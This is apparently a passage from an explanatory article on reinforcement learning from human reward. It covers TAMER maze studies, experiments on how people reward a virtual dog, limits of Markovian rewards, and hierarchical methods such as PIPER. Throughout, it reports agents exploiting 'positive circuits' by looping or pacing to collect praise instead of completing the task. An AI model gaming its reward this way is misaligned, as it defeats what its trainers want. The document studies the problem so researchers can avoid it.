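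Researchers seem to have worked around the problem without identifying it. They rarely set the discount factor below 0.9 for hand-written rewards. Besides TAMER, which used 0, Knox and Stone found six earlier systems that learned from a trainer's approval, and these used 0.7, 0.75 (twice), 0.9 (twice) and 0.99. Pilarski and colleagues used the 0.99 for a prosthetic arm with time steps of five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% as much as an immediate one.

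Knox and Stone first tested the effect of the discount factor on old data. They fitted a reward model to the marks of each of 19 Mountain Car trainers and let an agent learn from each model at various discount factors. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 agents ended up with the worst possible score, and at 0.99, 18 did. Yet all 19 collected more predicted reward per attempt at 1 than at 0. The researchers watched five of the failed agents, all of which were going round in circles. However, the trainers had given these marks to myopic agents and might have marked a far-sighted one differently.

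The next experiment therefore had people train far-sighted agents live. Workers on Mechanical Turk taught a simulated robot frog to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route takes 19 steps. One key gave +1 and another −1, and rapid presses made the signal stronger. Each person trained an agent with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, until it reached the water five times or took 300 steps.

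The agents ran VI-TAMER, which joins TAMER's model of the trainer's marks, $\hat H(s,a)$, to a standard planning method called value iteration. While the trainer's presses keep changing the model, a second process sweeps through all the cells and updates the value of each:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[\hat H(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')\Big]$$

The agent takes the action with the highest value in the brackets. To do this, it must know in advance where each action leads. About 40 sweeps fit into each 0.8-second step, so the agent's behaviour is close to the best possible for the marks it has received so far. If it still does the task badly, the fault lies in what it is maximising.

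After exclusions, 42 trainers remained. The reported significance tests imply that the agent reached the water all five times for 10 of 10 trainers at a discount factor of 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at 1. The groups are small, but the difference between discount factors of 0 and 1 is very unlikely to be chance ($p = 0.0006$). Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit.

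Some trainers changed their marks. At 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment than praise, and one person in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. But half of all the trainers who mainly punished still left a positive circuit somewhere in the maze.

If a trainer only punished, there would be no positive circuits, and the agent would hurry to the water to end the punishment. Knox and Stone reject punishment alone as a general strategy because it works only if every way of ending the task is good. If breaking the egg also ended the kitchen task, a robot that received only punishment would break the egg at once.

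### Letting the task continue

In these experiments, the agent receives no more praise once it reaches the goal. Knox and Stone removed this penalty by treating the task as continuing, so that an agent that reaches the goal returns to the start and keeps collecting marks. In the example, the robot that walks to the sink now receives +1 at every step forever, which is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Pacing is still worth 2.89, or 3.61 next to the sink.

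A generous trainer also does no harm in a continuing task. If the trainer adds 1 to every mark, walking and pacing both gain 10, so their order stays the same. In a task that ends at the sink, the same generosity favours pacing, which gains 10 while walking gains only 2.71.

Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form with 107 trainers. The agent now reached the water five times for 14 of 20 trainers at a discount factor of 0.9, 19 of 23 at 0.99 and 12 of 23 at 1. At 1, both totals are infinite, so the agent can't compare them. Below 1, the discount factor made no significant difference to success. According to the researchers, the agents at 0.99 were the first to learn successfully from a person's rewards while giving substantial weight to future ones.

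These far-sighted agents had also learned more than how to follow one route. Knox and Stone started the successful agents from ten cells off the best path. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of the 19 agents found the water from all ten. They then blocked the best path two cells before the water. Nine of the 19 agents at 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at 0 or 0.7. A myopic agent has learned only which moves the trainer liked, so it has no basis for choosing another route when those moves stop working. The agents may have differed in how much of the maze they had seen during training, which complicates the comparison for the off-path cells.

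### When the agent can't update every state

VI-TAMER can sweep through the whole maze because the maze has only 30 cells. In larger tasks, an agent has to concentrate on states near its current one, as most reinforcement learning algorithms do. Knox and Stone built a version called aVI-TAMER that does this by trying out 40-step sequences from the agent's current state. On the continuing task with a discount factor of 0.99, its agents took a median of 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER, and far fewer of them reached it ten times ($p = 0.0001$). One group had 19 trainers and the other had 22.

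Knox and Stone again suspect that the trainers' generosity is the cause. Every cell's value starts at 0 and most marks are positive, so the cells the agent has updated look better than the ones it hasn't. The agent therefore stays among those cells and keeps updating them. The trainer can't correct this by praising the last few steps before the water, because the agent never reaches them.

One remedy would be to start with high value estimates for unvisited cells, so that the agent visits them. Knox and Stone ruled this out for complex tasks in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, an earlier account of these studies. An agent that tries to explore everything ignores its trainer for a long time, which would tire and confuse the person. By 2014 they thought that mildly optimistic starting estimates, such as an estimate of the average mark, might work, but they hadn't tried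 them.

In a last experiment, with 59 trainers, the maze also had a pit, closer to the start than the water was. The best results again came from VI-TAMER on the continuing task. But when reaching the water or the pit ended the attempt, aVI-TAMER got to the water ten times more often than VI-TAMER did ($p = 0.04$). Knox and Stone explain this by saying that aVI-TAMER, the weaker planner, was less likely to find the positive circuits. When the reward is wrong, a better optimiser is a disadvantage, and more training or computing power would make the behaviour worse.

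### Reinforcement or communication

The experiments do not show why people give rewards that create loops. People may be trying to set up incentives but doing it carelessly, in which case they should correct the rewards once an agent exploits them. Or they may use praise to tell the agent that it did the right thing, without thinking of it as something the agent could collect. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, designed three sets of experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

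The task was to teach a virtual dog to walk home. On a grid of nine tiles, a path led up the left side and along the top to the house. The other four tiles were a garden the dog had to avoid. The trainer rated each move from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (a few treats).

In the first experiment, 39 people each rated single moves by 24 different dogs, which gave the researchers each person's rating of every possible move. The researchers also asked them whether a dog would prefer, for example, two scoldings followed by three praises, or nothing. Going by their own answers, 36 of the 39 had rated the moves in a way that made at least one loop worth repeating for a dog. One such loop ran up the path, down through the garden and back to the start, and earned the dog an average of 1.20 points.

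The marks mostly fell into two patterns. Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Sixteen others judged the tile the dog stepped on, so they praised the dog for staying on the path even when it walked away from the house. This second pattern weakens Knox and Stone's fix. If every step on the path earns +1, pacing up and down earns as much as walking home repeatedly, and only an extra reward at the door can make going home worth more. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, a first report on the same data, Ho, Littman and colleagues found only one person whose marks resembled a system of incentives.

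The wording of the scale could have suggested communication, since scolding and praise are forms of speech. Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 80 people. Half used a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and half used a purely verbal one. Loops appeared in the marks of 36 of the 40 people who used the physical scale and 35 of the 40 who used the verbal one.

People might still phase out their rewards as a dog learns, which would eventually remove the loops. In the second set of experiments, 37 people trained one dog that improved on a fixed schedule, whatever they did. On the eighth day, after two perfect days, the dog walked the loop through the garden and earned 0.67 points on average. Ho and colleagues report that 24 of the 37 trainers gave it a positive total. When another 41 people saw seven perfect days first, the average fell to 0.19, which is not clearly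 different from 0, although they still rewarded the correct steps along the way. This supports the communication account less strongly than the first experiment did. If trainers were only labelling moves as right or wrong, their rewards would stay the same however often the dog got a move right, so the decline fits better with trainers judging each move against what the dog usually does.

In the third set, the learners could exploit their trainers. In each of three experiments, 180 people trained a pictured dog or child, controlled by one of six algorithms, for ten short "days". Four algorithms maximised the sum of the marks. The other two treated each mark as evidence about the behaviour the trainer had in mind, much as Advise does, but reasoned about whole policies instead of one action at a time. Ho and colleagues had checked with simulated teachers that all six could learn the task in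 time if the rewards came mainly at the house.

All six learned to stay on the path. The two that treated marks as evidence were much more likely to learn the whole task, while the others tended to stay on the path and collect praise without going in. The reward-maximisers that could plan ahead were generally harder to train than those that learned by trial and error, which matches Knox and Stone's result for the weaker planner.

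The trainers didn't cut the rewards that the learners were exploiting, even though they believed that a bonus depended on how well the learner did afterwards. They rewarded the reward-maximisers at least as much as the other learners for correct steps on the way to the house. In the first of the three experiments, they gave slightly more to the planners, which were best able to exploit the rewards, than to the trial-and-error learners.

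The same habit of praising each correct move could explain both this result and the maze experiment, although trainers of far-sighted agents punished more in the maze. Knox and Stone counted all the marks in a session, whereas Ho and colleagues looked at the marks for correct steps. An agent that goes in circles makes more wrong moves and so attracts more punishment, even if its trainer praises each correct move as before. Trainers in the third set of experiments saw at most a hundred moves each, so people might learn to withhold praise with more practice or with instruction.

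### The choice for tasks with parts

A myopic agent never gets stuck in these loops, because it doesn't add up marks. But the trainer has to do all the planning ahead, for example by approving the kitchen robot's detour around the stool as soon as it begins. If someone then moved the stool, the trainer would have to start marking again, because the robot has learned only which moves to make in which places, not the goal of getting eggs to the sink safely.

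A far-sighted agent could in principle work out the new route. But in a task with several parts, each subtask that the trainer rewards separately is another place where the robot might get stuck in a loop. If the trainer praises the robot for picking up an egg at the right point in the order and objects only mildly when it puts the egg back, the robot can earn more by repeating these two actions than by making the delivery. Far-sighted learning worked in the maze because the agent could sweep through all the states, which is impractical for a robot whose state consists of thirty numbers.

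A discount factor between 0 and 1 gives up most of the benefit of far-sighted learning. In the sink example, the robot stops pacing once $\gamma$ is below about 0.82. At that setting, a 10-point delivery thirty steps away adds less than 0.03 points to the return, so the robot is nearly as short-sighted as at $\gamma = 0$. Knox and Stone recommended myopic learning for practical use and far-sighted learning as a subject for research. People who train language models on scores for single reasoning steps face a similar choice between adding up the scores and treating each one separately.

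Ho and colleagues' evidence-reading learners suggest a way to avoid this problem, because they can reason about the whole task without treating praise as a reward to accumulate. One of the two considered only policies that would be best for some labelling of the tiles as good, bad or neutral, so it was in effect inferring the trainer's goal. At first it learned more slowly than the other, which considered every possible policy, because it treated praise for a step on the path as evidence that the path itself was valuable. It eventually learned the task, on a grid of nine tiles where the researchers could list all 398 candidate policies.

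## What a reward for single actions cannot express

A flat reward may fail to convey what the trainer wants even if the trainer never presses the wrong button and always means the same thing by "good", and the agent never gets stuck in a loop. The reward depends only on the current state and action, but what the trainer wants sometimes depends on what happened earlier.

### The halfway state

The kitchen robot has delivered one apple and one egg, and one of each remains on the table. The alternation rule requires an apple next if the egg went into the sink last, and an egg if the apple did. The robot's state is the same in both cases, because its thirty numbers give the items' positions but not the order in which the robot delivered them.

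A trainer who applies the rule correctly will therefore approve of picking up an apple in this halfway state on some runs and object to it on others. If both kinds of run are equally common and the marks are +1 and −1, TAMER's model predicts about 0 for either item. Advise counts as many "right" marks as "wrong" ones for each item, so it favors neither. More marks of the same kind won't help either algorithm choose between the items.

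The problem lies in the flat reward itself, as a short proof shows. Write A for delivering an apple and E for delivering an egg. AEAE and EAEA alternate, while AEEA and EAAE break the rule on the third trip. All four orders pass through the halfway state. Let $G_{AE}$ be the return from that state onwards if the robot takes the apple and then the egg, and $G_{EA}$ the return if it takes them the other way round. Under a flat reward, these two numbers are the same however the robot got there. So, for any discount factor above 0:

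- AEAE beats AEEA only if $G_{AE} > G_{EA}$, because the two orders start in the same way.
- EAEA beats EAAE only if $G_{EA} > G_{AE}$, for the same reason.

They can't both be true, so no flat reward ranks the two alternating orders above the other two. If a reward makes both alternating orders optimal, then $G_{AE}$ and $G_{EA}$ are equal, so AEEA and EAAE are optimal too.

A flat reward can favour one alternating order. For example, it could add 5 points for delivering an egg when the sink holds just one apple, and 5 for delivering an apple when the sink holds one of each. AEAE earns a bonus of 10, and a robot that always follows that order never breaks the rule. But EAEA, which is just as good, earns no bonus, while AEEA and EAAE, which break the rule, earn 5 each. If someone else puts the first egg in the sink, this reward leads the robot to deliver two apples in a row.

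The proof assumes that the robot's state is the same after both deliveries. If the robot parked in a different place after delivering apples than after delivering eggs, its position could show which it had delivered last. Some of the flat rewards that a language model wrote for Qian and colleagues relied on the robot's location to identify the last delivery, and they produced unintended behaviour.

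### What it takes to express a task

Whether the reward for AEAE succeeds depends on what counts as the task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that a flat reward can always express a task defined as a single policy with one definite action per state. If the task never ends, the reward can simply give 1 point for the policy's action and 0 for any other. They consider this standard too weak because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in complex environments. The reward must therefore also rank imperfect policies correctly.

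Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three richer kinds of task:

- A set of acceptable policies. The reward must give each of them a higher expected return than any other policy. In the stricter version, the acceptable policies must also tie for best.
- An ordering of policies, which may have several grades and may leave some pairs unranked. The expected returns must follow the same order.
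- An ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. Here the designer ranks what happened rather than the policy that produced it.

They prove that each kind includes tasks that no flat reward can express. For example, no flat reward can express the set "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where always going north, south, east or west is equally acceptable. Their main counterexample is a smaller world with two states and the same two actions in each. The agent goes from the first state to the second whatever it does, and the designer wants it to use each action once.

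As an ordering of trajectories, this task ranks "action 1, then action 2" and "action 2, then action 1" above the two sequences that repeat an action. Together, the two good sequences contain the same actions, in the same states and at the same times, as the two bad ones. The two pairs therefore have the same total return under any flat reward, so the good sequences can't both have higher returns than the bad ones. The same world is also a counterexample for the other two kinds of task, with the four policies in place of the four sequences.

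In another of the paper's examples, the designer requires a particular action in a state that the agent never enters. No reward can enforce this requirement, but the failure seems less troubling because policies that differ only in that state produce identical behaviour.

### Checking whether a suitable reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that there is none. Let $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ be the number of times that policy $\pi$ can expect to take action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted. The policy's expected return is then a weighted sum of the rewards:

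$$V^\pi(s_0) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It lists the neighbours of the set, which are the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.
2. It computes $\rho_\pi$ for the acceptable policies and their neighbours.
3. It looks for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same return and put this return above every neighbour's by a margin $\epsilon$. Linear programming, a standard method for problems of this form, finds the rewards with the largest margin.
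4. If the margin is above 0, the rewards express the task. Otherwise no flat reward does.

The algorithm can ignore the remaining policies because any policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal. If the starting policy is unacceptable, these changes must produce a neighbour before they reach the acceptable set. The starting policy is therefore no better than that neighbour, which the rewards already rank below the acceptable policies.

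This reasoning also gives a test that can be done by hand. If a flat reward can separate the acceptable policies from the rest, then any acceptable policy can be turned into any other by changing one state's action at a time while keeping the policy acceptable at every step. Alternation fails this test because turning AEAE into EAEA requires changing both the robot's first choice and its choice in the halfway state, and making either change first breaks the rule.

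The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the world and of the task description, but that description can be enormous. With five actions and only ten states, there are $5^{10}$, or nearly 9.8 million, policies to rank. If the reward may take only finitely many values, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. A task that can be expressed in each of several worlds may have no single reward that works in all of them, which matters if someone might move the stool.

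The researchers tested how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small worlds, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all the worlds, some sets had no suitable reward, and a smaller share had one when the acceptable policies were less alike. Random sets poorly represent what people want, so these shares don't indicate how often a real trainer would run into the problem.

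### When a reward is enough

The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, is the claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a person's preferences for this to hold. The preferences are between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. A flat reward can represent them if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

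1. Completeness: the person can compare any two options, even if only to be indifferent.
2. Transitivity: preferences don't go round in circles.
3. Independence: someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble between Y and Z.
4. Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step.

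The first four are the classic axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which guarantee a utility $u$ for every history. The fifth requires that

$$u(t \cdot h_1) - u(t \cdot h_2) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(h_1) - u(h_2)\big]$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with the step $t$ in front. Utility then breaks down into a reward for each step plus the discounted utility of the rest, $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$. The discount may vary from step to step.

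Alternation violates the fifth axiom. If each delivery is one step, "apple, egg" and "egg, apple" both alternate, so the person likes them equally. With another egg in front, "egg, apple, egg" still alternates but "egg, egg, apple" doesn't, so the person prefers "egg, apple, egg". The axiom doesn't allow this preference, because the difference in value between the original two sequences is 0, and any factor times 0 is still 0.

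Alternation is compatible with the first four axioms, since a person could value each history by its number of correct alternations. Bowling and colleagues show that these four axioms are enough for a reward that depends on the history as well as the current step. The reward for step $t$ after history $h$ is the utility it adds, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$. But in general, computing this reward requires remembering the entire history.

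The theorem makes assumptions about how preferences between histories become preferences between policies. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe these assumptions as one natural choice among several and expect others to be worth exploring. The axioms are also open to dispute. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that accepting the reward hypothesis means encoding only goals that have no incomparable or incommensurable values. For example, a trainer violates the completeness axiom if they have no answer to how many close passes by the stool are as bad as one repeated apple.

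### Rewards that depend on the subtask

Qian and colleagues prove two properties of their hierarchical rewards, both meant to show that these can express more than flat ones.

The high-level reward $r_H(o^-, s, o)$ scores the choice of subtask $o$ in state $s$ and also depends on the previous subtask $o^-$. Their proof imagines two subtasks that lead to the same state but call for different continuations, which is exactly the robot's situation halfway through. The designer can set

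$$r_H(\text{deliver egg}, s, \text{fetch apple}) > r_H(\text{deliver egg}, s, \text{fetch egg})$$

and reverse the inequality when the previous subtask was "deliver apple". Both alternating orders can then be optimal. Qian and colleagues conclude that flat rewards fail to express this rule, which goes too far if the robot only has to obey it from a fixed start. The flat reward for AEAE would lead the robot to a perfect score on their own measure of alternation.

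The low-level reward $r_L(s, o, a)$ scores movements and depends on the current subtask, whereas a flat reward does not. In the experiment, the robot had to avoid the stool both when fetching an egg and when delivering one. During a delivery, the state includes the egg in the robot's grip, so a flat reward is enough. On the way to fetch an item, the grip is empty whether the robot wants an apple or an egg, so a flat reward must score the same movement equally on both trips. It could penalise closeness to the stool on every trip, as a hand-written flat reward in the study effectively did, but that restricts the apple trips unnecessarily. If the robot always follows the order apple, egg, apple, egg (AEAE), the next item can be inferred from those left on the table, and a flat reward is again enough.

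The proof for the low level uses the fact that a flat reward is the same for every subtask. This shows that the two reward functions differ, but a different flat reward may still produce the desired behaviour, as it does when the order is fixed.

### Adding memory to the state

The usual reply to all these examples is that the state is incomplete. If the designer adds the relevant history to the state, the reward again depends only on the current state. Qian and colleagues' high-level reward includes history implicitly, since the pair $(o^-, s)$ acts as the state when the agent chooses a subtask.

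For alternation, the robot needs to remember the kind of its last delivery ("none", "apple" or "egg"). This splits the halfway state in two. A reward of 5 points for every delivery that differs in kind from the one before gives both alternating orders 15 points, AEEA and EAAE 10, and AAEE and EEAA 5 (ignoring discounting). The robot's policy must also have access to the kind of the last delivery. Otherwise the robot would sometimes get 5 points and sometimes 0 for the same action in what looks like the same state, and it couldn't know which to expect.

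Enlarging the state also works in other cases. Bowling and colleagues cite a follow-up by Abel and colleagues (2022) that resolves the two-state counterexample by constructing a larger state. *Bridging Deep Reinforcement Learning and Motion Planning for Model-Free Navigation* (2025) uses a navigation reward that a robot receives for its first visit to a region but not for repeat visits. Adding one remembered quantity to the state turns this into a flat reward.

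Longer rules need more memory:

| What the robot remembers | Number of possible values |
|---|---|
| Kind of the last delivery, with two kinds | 3 |
| Kinds of the last three deliveries in order, with two kinds | 15 |
| Kinds of the last three deliveries in order, with ten kinds | 1,111 |
| Complete order of deliveries, with ten different items | 9,864,101 |
| Every action in a run of 84 steps, with five actions | about $5 \times 10^{58}$ |

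The first four counts include the start of a run, when the robot has made fewer deliveries. In the worst case, the number of states grows by the factor in the right-hand column. Storing only what the rule depends on keeps this factor small. Alternation needs three values however many items the table holds. Some rules need unlimited memory. If the robot must never deliver more eggs than apples and the supply is endless, it has to remember a difference that can grow forever. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends reward machines, which store the relevant history in a finite automaton, to tasks that involve counting.

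A programmer can decide what the agent should remember only after learning the rule. If nobody has written the rule down, the agent would have to notice that the trainer judges the same action differently in the same state, and then work out which past event explains the difference.

Which event matters can be ambiguous even in the kitchen. In the halfway state, "a different kind from the last delivery" and "the same kind as the first delivery" always pick out the same item, so marks given there can't distinguish the two rules. The rules differ at the second pick-up, but the robot has to consider both to know that it should look there.

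### Risk and competing objectives

Memory also helps with attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate give the example of choosing between a sure 5 points and a 50% chance of 11. The gamble is worth 5.5 points on average, so an ordinary agent takes it. Many people would prefer the sure 5 points. Economists model this caution with a utility that rises with points, but more and more slowly, such as the square root. The sure 5 points then have a utility of 2.24, and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66.

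Skalse and Abate prove that no flat reward can build in this caution if the discount factor is at least 0.5. If two flat rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same way, the return of one is a rescaled and shifted version of the other's. So the return of one flat reward cannot be the square root of another's, except in trivial cases. A flat reward fails here because the right choice depends on how many points the agent already has. With 100 points, for example, the square root slightly favours the gamble (10.27 against 10.25). An agent can take this into account if its state includes its running total. Abel and Ho cite work by Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) that uses a similar addition to the state to pursue goals such as keeping a total within a range.

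The theorem covers all conceivable trajectories, including ones that are impossible in a particular world. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a flat reward can transform the return in any way in a tree-shaped world, where only one path leads to each state and the state therefore determines the whole history.

Competing objectives can raise a problem that memory doesn't solve. Skalse and Abate show that one flat reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. Except in degenerate cases, this rules out giving one objective strict priority over another, judging a policy by its worst objective, and maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another.

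Suppose the person wants the eggs delivered as fast as possible, with at most a 10% chance of hitting the stool. They prefer a slow route with a 10% risk to a fast one with a 20% risk, because the fast one exceeds the limit. Now suppose the robot flips a coin and, on heads, takes a third route with no risk instead. The overall risk drops to 5% with the slow route and 10% with the fast one. Both plans are now acceptable, so the person prefers the one with the fast route. This reversal violates independence, as Bowling and colleagues show for constraints of this kind. Even a reward with a complete memory of the run requires independence, so no such reward can represent these preferences. The 10% limit applies to how often the robot hits the stool across many runs, which can't be determined from a single run.

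A designer can instead use several flat rewards together. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that this can characterise any set of policies that choose one definite action per state, including sets like the one in the two-state world. However, the agent then needs an algorithm that can handle several rewards.

Skalse and Abate also consider wishes about what the agent could do. For example, "always be able to get back to the start" requires the robot to avoid places it couldn't return from, even if it never goes back. In any one kitchen, a designer could list those places and penalise entering them, but no single flat reward expresses the wish in every kitchen, because the places depend on the layout.

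### Expressing a task and learning it

Abel and colleagues set aside how an agent learns from the reward. A task that a flat reward can express may still be hard to teach, and adding memory can make teaching harder. If the robot has to remember ten yes-or-no facts, each situation has up to 1,024 versions. The trainer may have to mark many of them separately unless the agent can tell which facts are irrelevant.

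Some algorithms learn from experience what to remember. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, use the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and hasn't yet received it. They combined two standard reinforcement learning algorithms with methods that infer an automaton from the rewards received so far, and proved that some of the combinations eventually reach an optimal policy. This could take a long time when the rewards come from a person pressing one of two buttons. People's marks are also noisy, and ordinary reward machines allow only deterministic rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) removes that restriction.

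Even with the right memory, the timing of the reward affects learning. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes tasks whose reward directly supports the steps that update the memory from tasks whose reward doesn't. In the kitchen, every delivery updates the memory and earns 10 points. A robot that must first check a shopping list may earn nothing for checking it, which would make that step harder to learn. A trainer could approve of the check when it happens, but only if they realise the robot will need the information later.

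A salad-making task that Qian and colleagues tested also shows the gap between what a reward can express and what people obtain in practice. A flat reward could express the preferred order for chopping the vegetables, but only one of the flat rewards the language model wrote expressed it correctly.

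## Which level of a task a judgement refers to

The kitchen robot carries an egg past the stool, and the trainer presses "bad". At least three mistakes could explain the press:

- The robot chose the wrong subtask. The trainer wants both apples out of the way first.
- The robot broke the order. Its last delivery was also an egg, so an apple was due.
- The robot took a bad route. An egg was due, but the robot passed too close to the stool.

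If the problem was the route, the robot should keep fetching eggs but learn to steer around the stool. If the problem was the choice of eggs, it should have picked up an apple instead. A learning algorithm that attributes the problem to the wrong level may teach the robot to avoid eggs when it only needed to avoid the stool.

### Separating the explanations

Bayes' rule shows how little the press reveals. Suppose for simplicity that there are only two explanations, a wrong subtask and a wrong route, each with a probability of 50%, and that 90% of the trainer's marks are correct. The correct mark is "bad" under both explanations, so

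$$P(\text{wrong route} \mid \text{bad}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5} = 0.5$$

Ten more "bad" marks for the same trip would still leave the probability of a wrong route at 50%. The timing of the press might help, since a trainer who disliked the choice of an egg could have objected when the robot picked it up. If a press beside the stool is three times as likely from someone who objects to the route as from someone who objects to the egg, the probability of a wrong route rises to 75%. But some trainers react late or keep disapproving for the whole trip.

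The robot learns more by carrying the same egg along a route well clear of the stool, because this trip is good if only the original route was wrong but bad if the subtask was wrong. With a trainer who is right 90% of the time, a "good" is nine times as likely in the first case (0.9 against 0.1), so each one multiplies the odds that only the route was wrong by 9. With a trainer who is wrong a third of the time, roughly the error rate measured in one experiment with human trainers, each "good" only doubles those odds.

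| "Good" marks for the detour, with no "bad" ones | P(wrong route), 90% of marks correct | P(wrong route), two-thirds of marks correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 67% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 89% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 94% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 97% |

To get above 95% confidence, the robot needs two marks from the more accurate trainer or five from the other, provided all the marks agree. But even if the route really was at fault, the less accurate trainer would approve five detours in a row only 13% of the time. When marks conflict, the robot's confidence depends on the lead of one kind over the other, as in Advise. A lead of five takes about 14 trips on average with the less accurate trainer, while a lead of two takes about 2.4 trips with the more accurate one, whose marks are correct 90% of the time.

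The example also assumes that the robot made only one mistake. If it made both, the detours will keep getting "bad" marks, and the robot will learn that the subtask was wrong but nothing about the stool. The detour must be acceptable to the trainer and follow the same kind of delivery as the original trip. The trainer's errors must be independent, though people probably repeat their mistakes. "Good" must also describe the trip itself. If the trainer is comparing the robot with its past behaviour, "good" might mean only that the robot has improved.

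A detour can't show whether the trainer objects to the subtask itself or to the order of the subtasks. To test this, the robot would have to fetch an egg just after delivering an apple, with the other apple still on the table. A trainer who wants the apples moved first will object, and one who wants alternation will approve. The robot has to change only one thing in each test. If it reacts to the first "bad" by changing both the item and the route, the next "good" won't show which change the trainer liked.

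### When a sound choice looks bad

A further difficulty is that a well-chosen subtask can go badly while the robot is still learning to carry eggs. Suppose an egg trip takes sixty steps, which subtract 6 points, and a delivery adds 10, so a success is worth 4 points and a failure −6. If the robot succeeds on 20% of its egg trips, choosing an egg is worth $0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times (-6) = -4$ points on average. Once it succeeds on 90%, the same choice is worth 3. An apple trip that succeeds 70% of the time is worth 1, so the upper level first learns to avoid eggs and later has to unlearn this. A trainer who presses "bad" whenever the robot fumbles an egg could cause the same shift.

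This is a case of non-stationarity, where the problem changes while the agent is learning to solve it. Klissarov and colleagues describe how it can reinforce itself. When an option fails in some state, the agent may lower its estimate of the option's chance of success there and try it less often, so the option gets less of the practice it needs. For example, a robot that stops trying to carry eggs after failing won't get better at carrying them.

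One remedy for non-stationarity in hierarchical learning is to learn the subtasks first and then freeze them. Another is to start by having the upper level pick subtasks at random, so that each gets some practice. Many algorithms also keep learning from a record of past behaviour, called a replay buffer, whose older entries show what the lower level did when it was less skilled. To correct for this, Nachum and colleagues (2018) relabel each entry with the option that would now be most likely to produce the recorded actions. Klissarov and colleagues conclude that researchers still have a limited understanding of non-stationarity, both in theory and in experiments.

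Freezing the subtasks is awkward with a human trainer, who would have to finish teaching the robot to carry eggs before judging its choices. If the trainer later corrected how the robot carries eggs, some of the earlier judgements of those choices would be out of date.

### PIPER: replacing old rewards

*PIPER* (Singh, Suttle and colleagues, 2024) updates the rewards in the replay buffer. The upper level of its agent sets a subgoal, such as a position for a robot's gripper, every 7 to 15 steps, and the lower level tries to reach it. The buffer normally holds the reward the agent collected along the way, which depends on the lower level's skill at the time. PIPER instead trains a reward model on comparisons between sequences of subgoals. Each time the agent learns from an old entry, it replaces the stored reward with the model's current prediction, which depends on the state and the subgoal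 but not on how well the lower level did.

The researchers considered it impractical to collect enough comparisons from people, so a program makes them. Each sequence loses a point for every subgoal after which the robot is still away from its final goal, and the program prefers the sequence that loses fewer points. Most early sequences never reach the goal and would tie, so the program also compares them as if a state the robot reached had been the goal, a technique known as hindsight relabelling. The program also adds a small credit for subgoals that the lower level currently predicts it will achieve, which discourages the upper level from setting impossible subgoals.

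The team tested PIPER on five simulated robot tasks: crossing a maze, moving a block to a target, pushing a block, fitting a hollow block over a post and opening a microwave. They report success rates above 50%, while most of the other methods made little progress. An agent without levels did much worse with the same kind of simulated comparisons. But a method with hand-designed movements beat PIPER in the maze, and an ordinary learner with a detailed hand-written reward beat it in the maze and at pushing, though that learner failed to open the microwave. The team also gave PIPER's lower level one human demonstration on every task except the maze.

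Singh and colleagues used real human preferences only for a rival method without levels, which did poorly on every task. The experiments therefore give no direct evidence that PIPER would work with a human judge. They point out that people might prefer paths that avoid hitting walls, and that their simulated comparisons don't capture this preference. Wanting an egg kept away from a stool is a similar preference.

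They also claim that replacing the rewards eliminates non-stationarity, which seems too strong. The old entries still record where a less skilled lower level ended up, and the program's comparisons also depend on those outcomes. If the gripper misses a well-chosen subgoal and the robot never reaches its goal, the sequence can lose the comparison because of poor execution.

### MENTOR: judging the subgoal alone

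In *MENTOR* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), the annotator sees two situations, each with a proposed subgoal and the final goal, and picks the better proposal or declares a tie. Because the question leaves out execution, the answer can refer only to the upper level. A reward model learns from these answers and is used to train the upper level, while the lower level is rewarded for reaching the subgoals.

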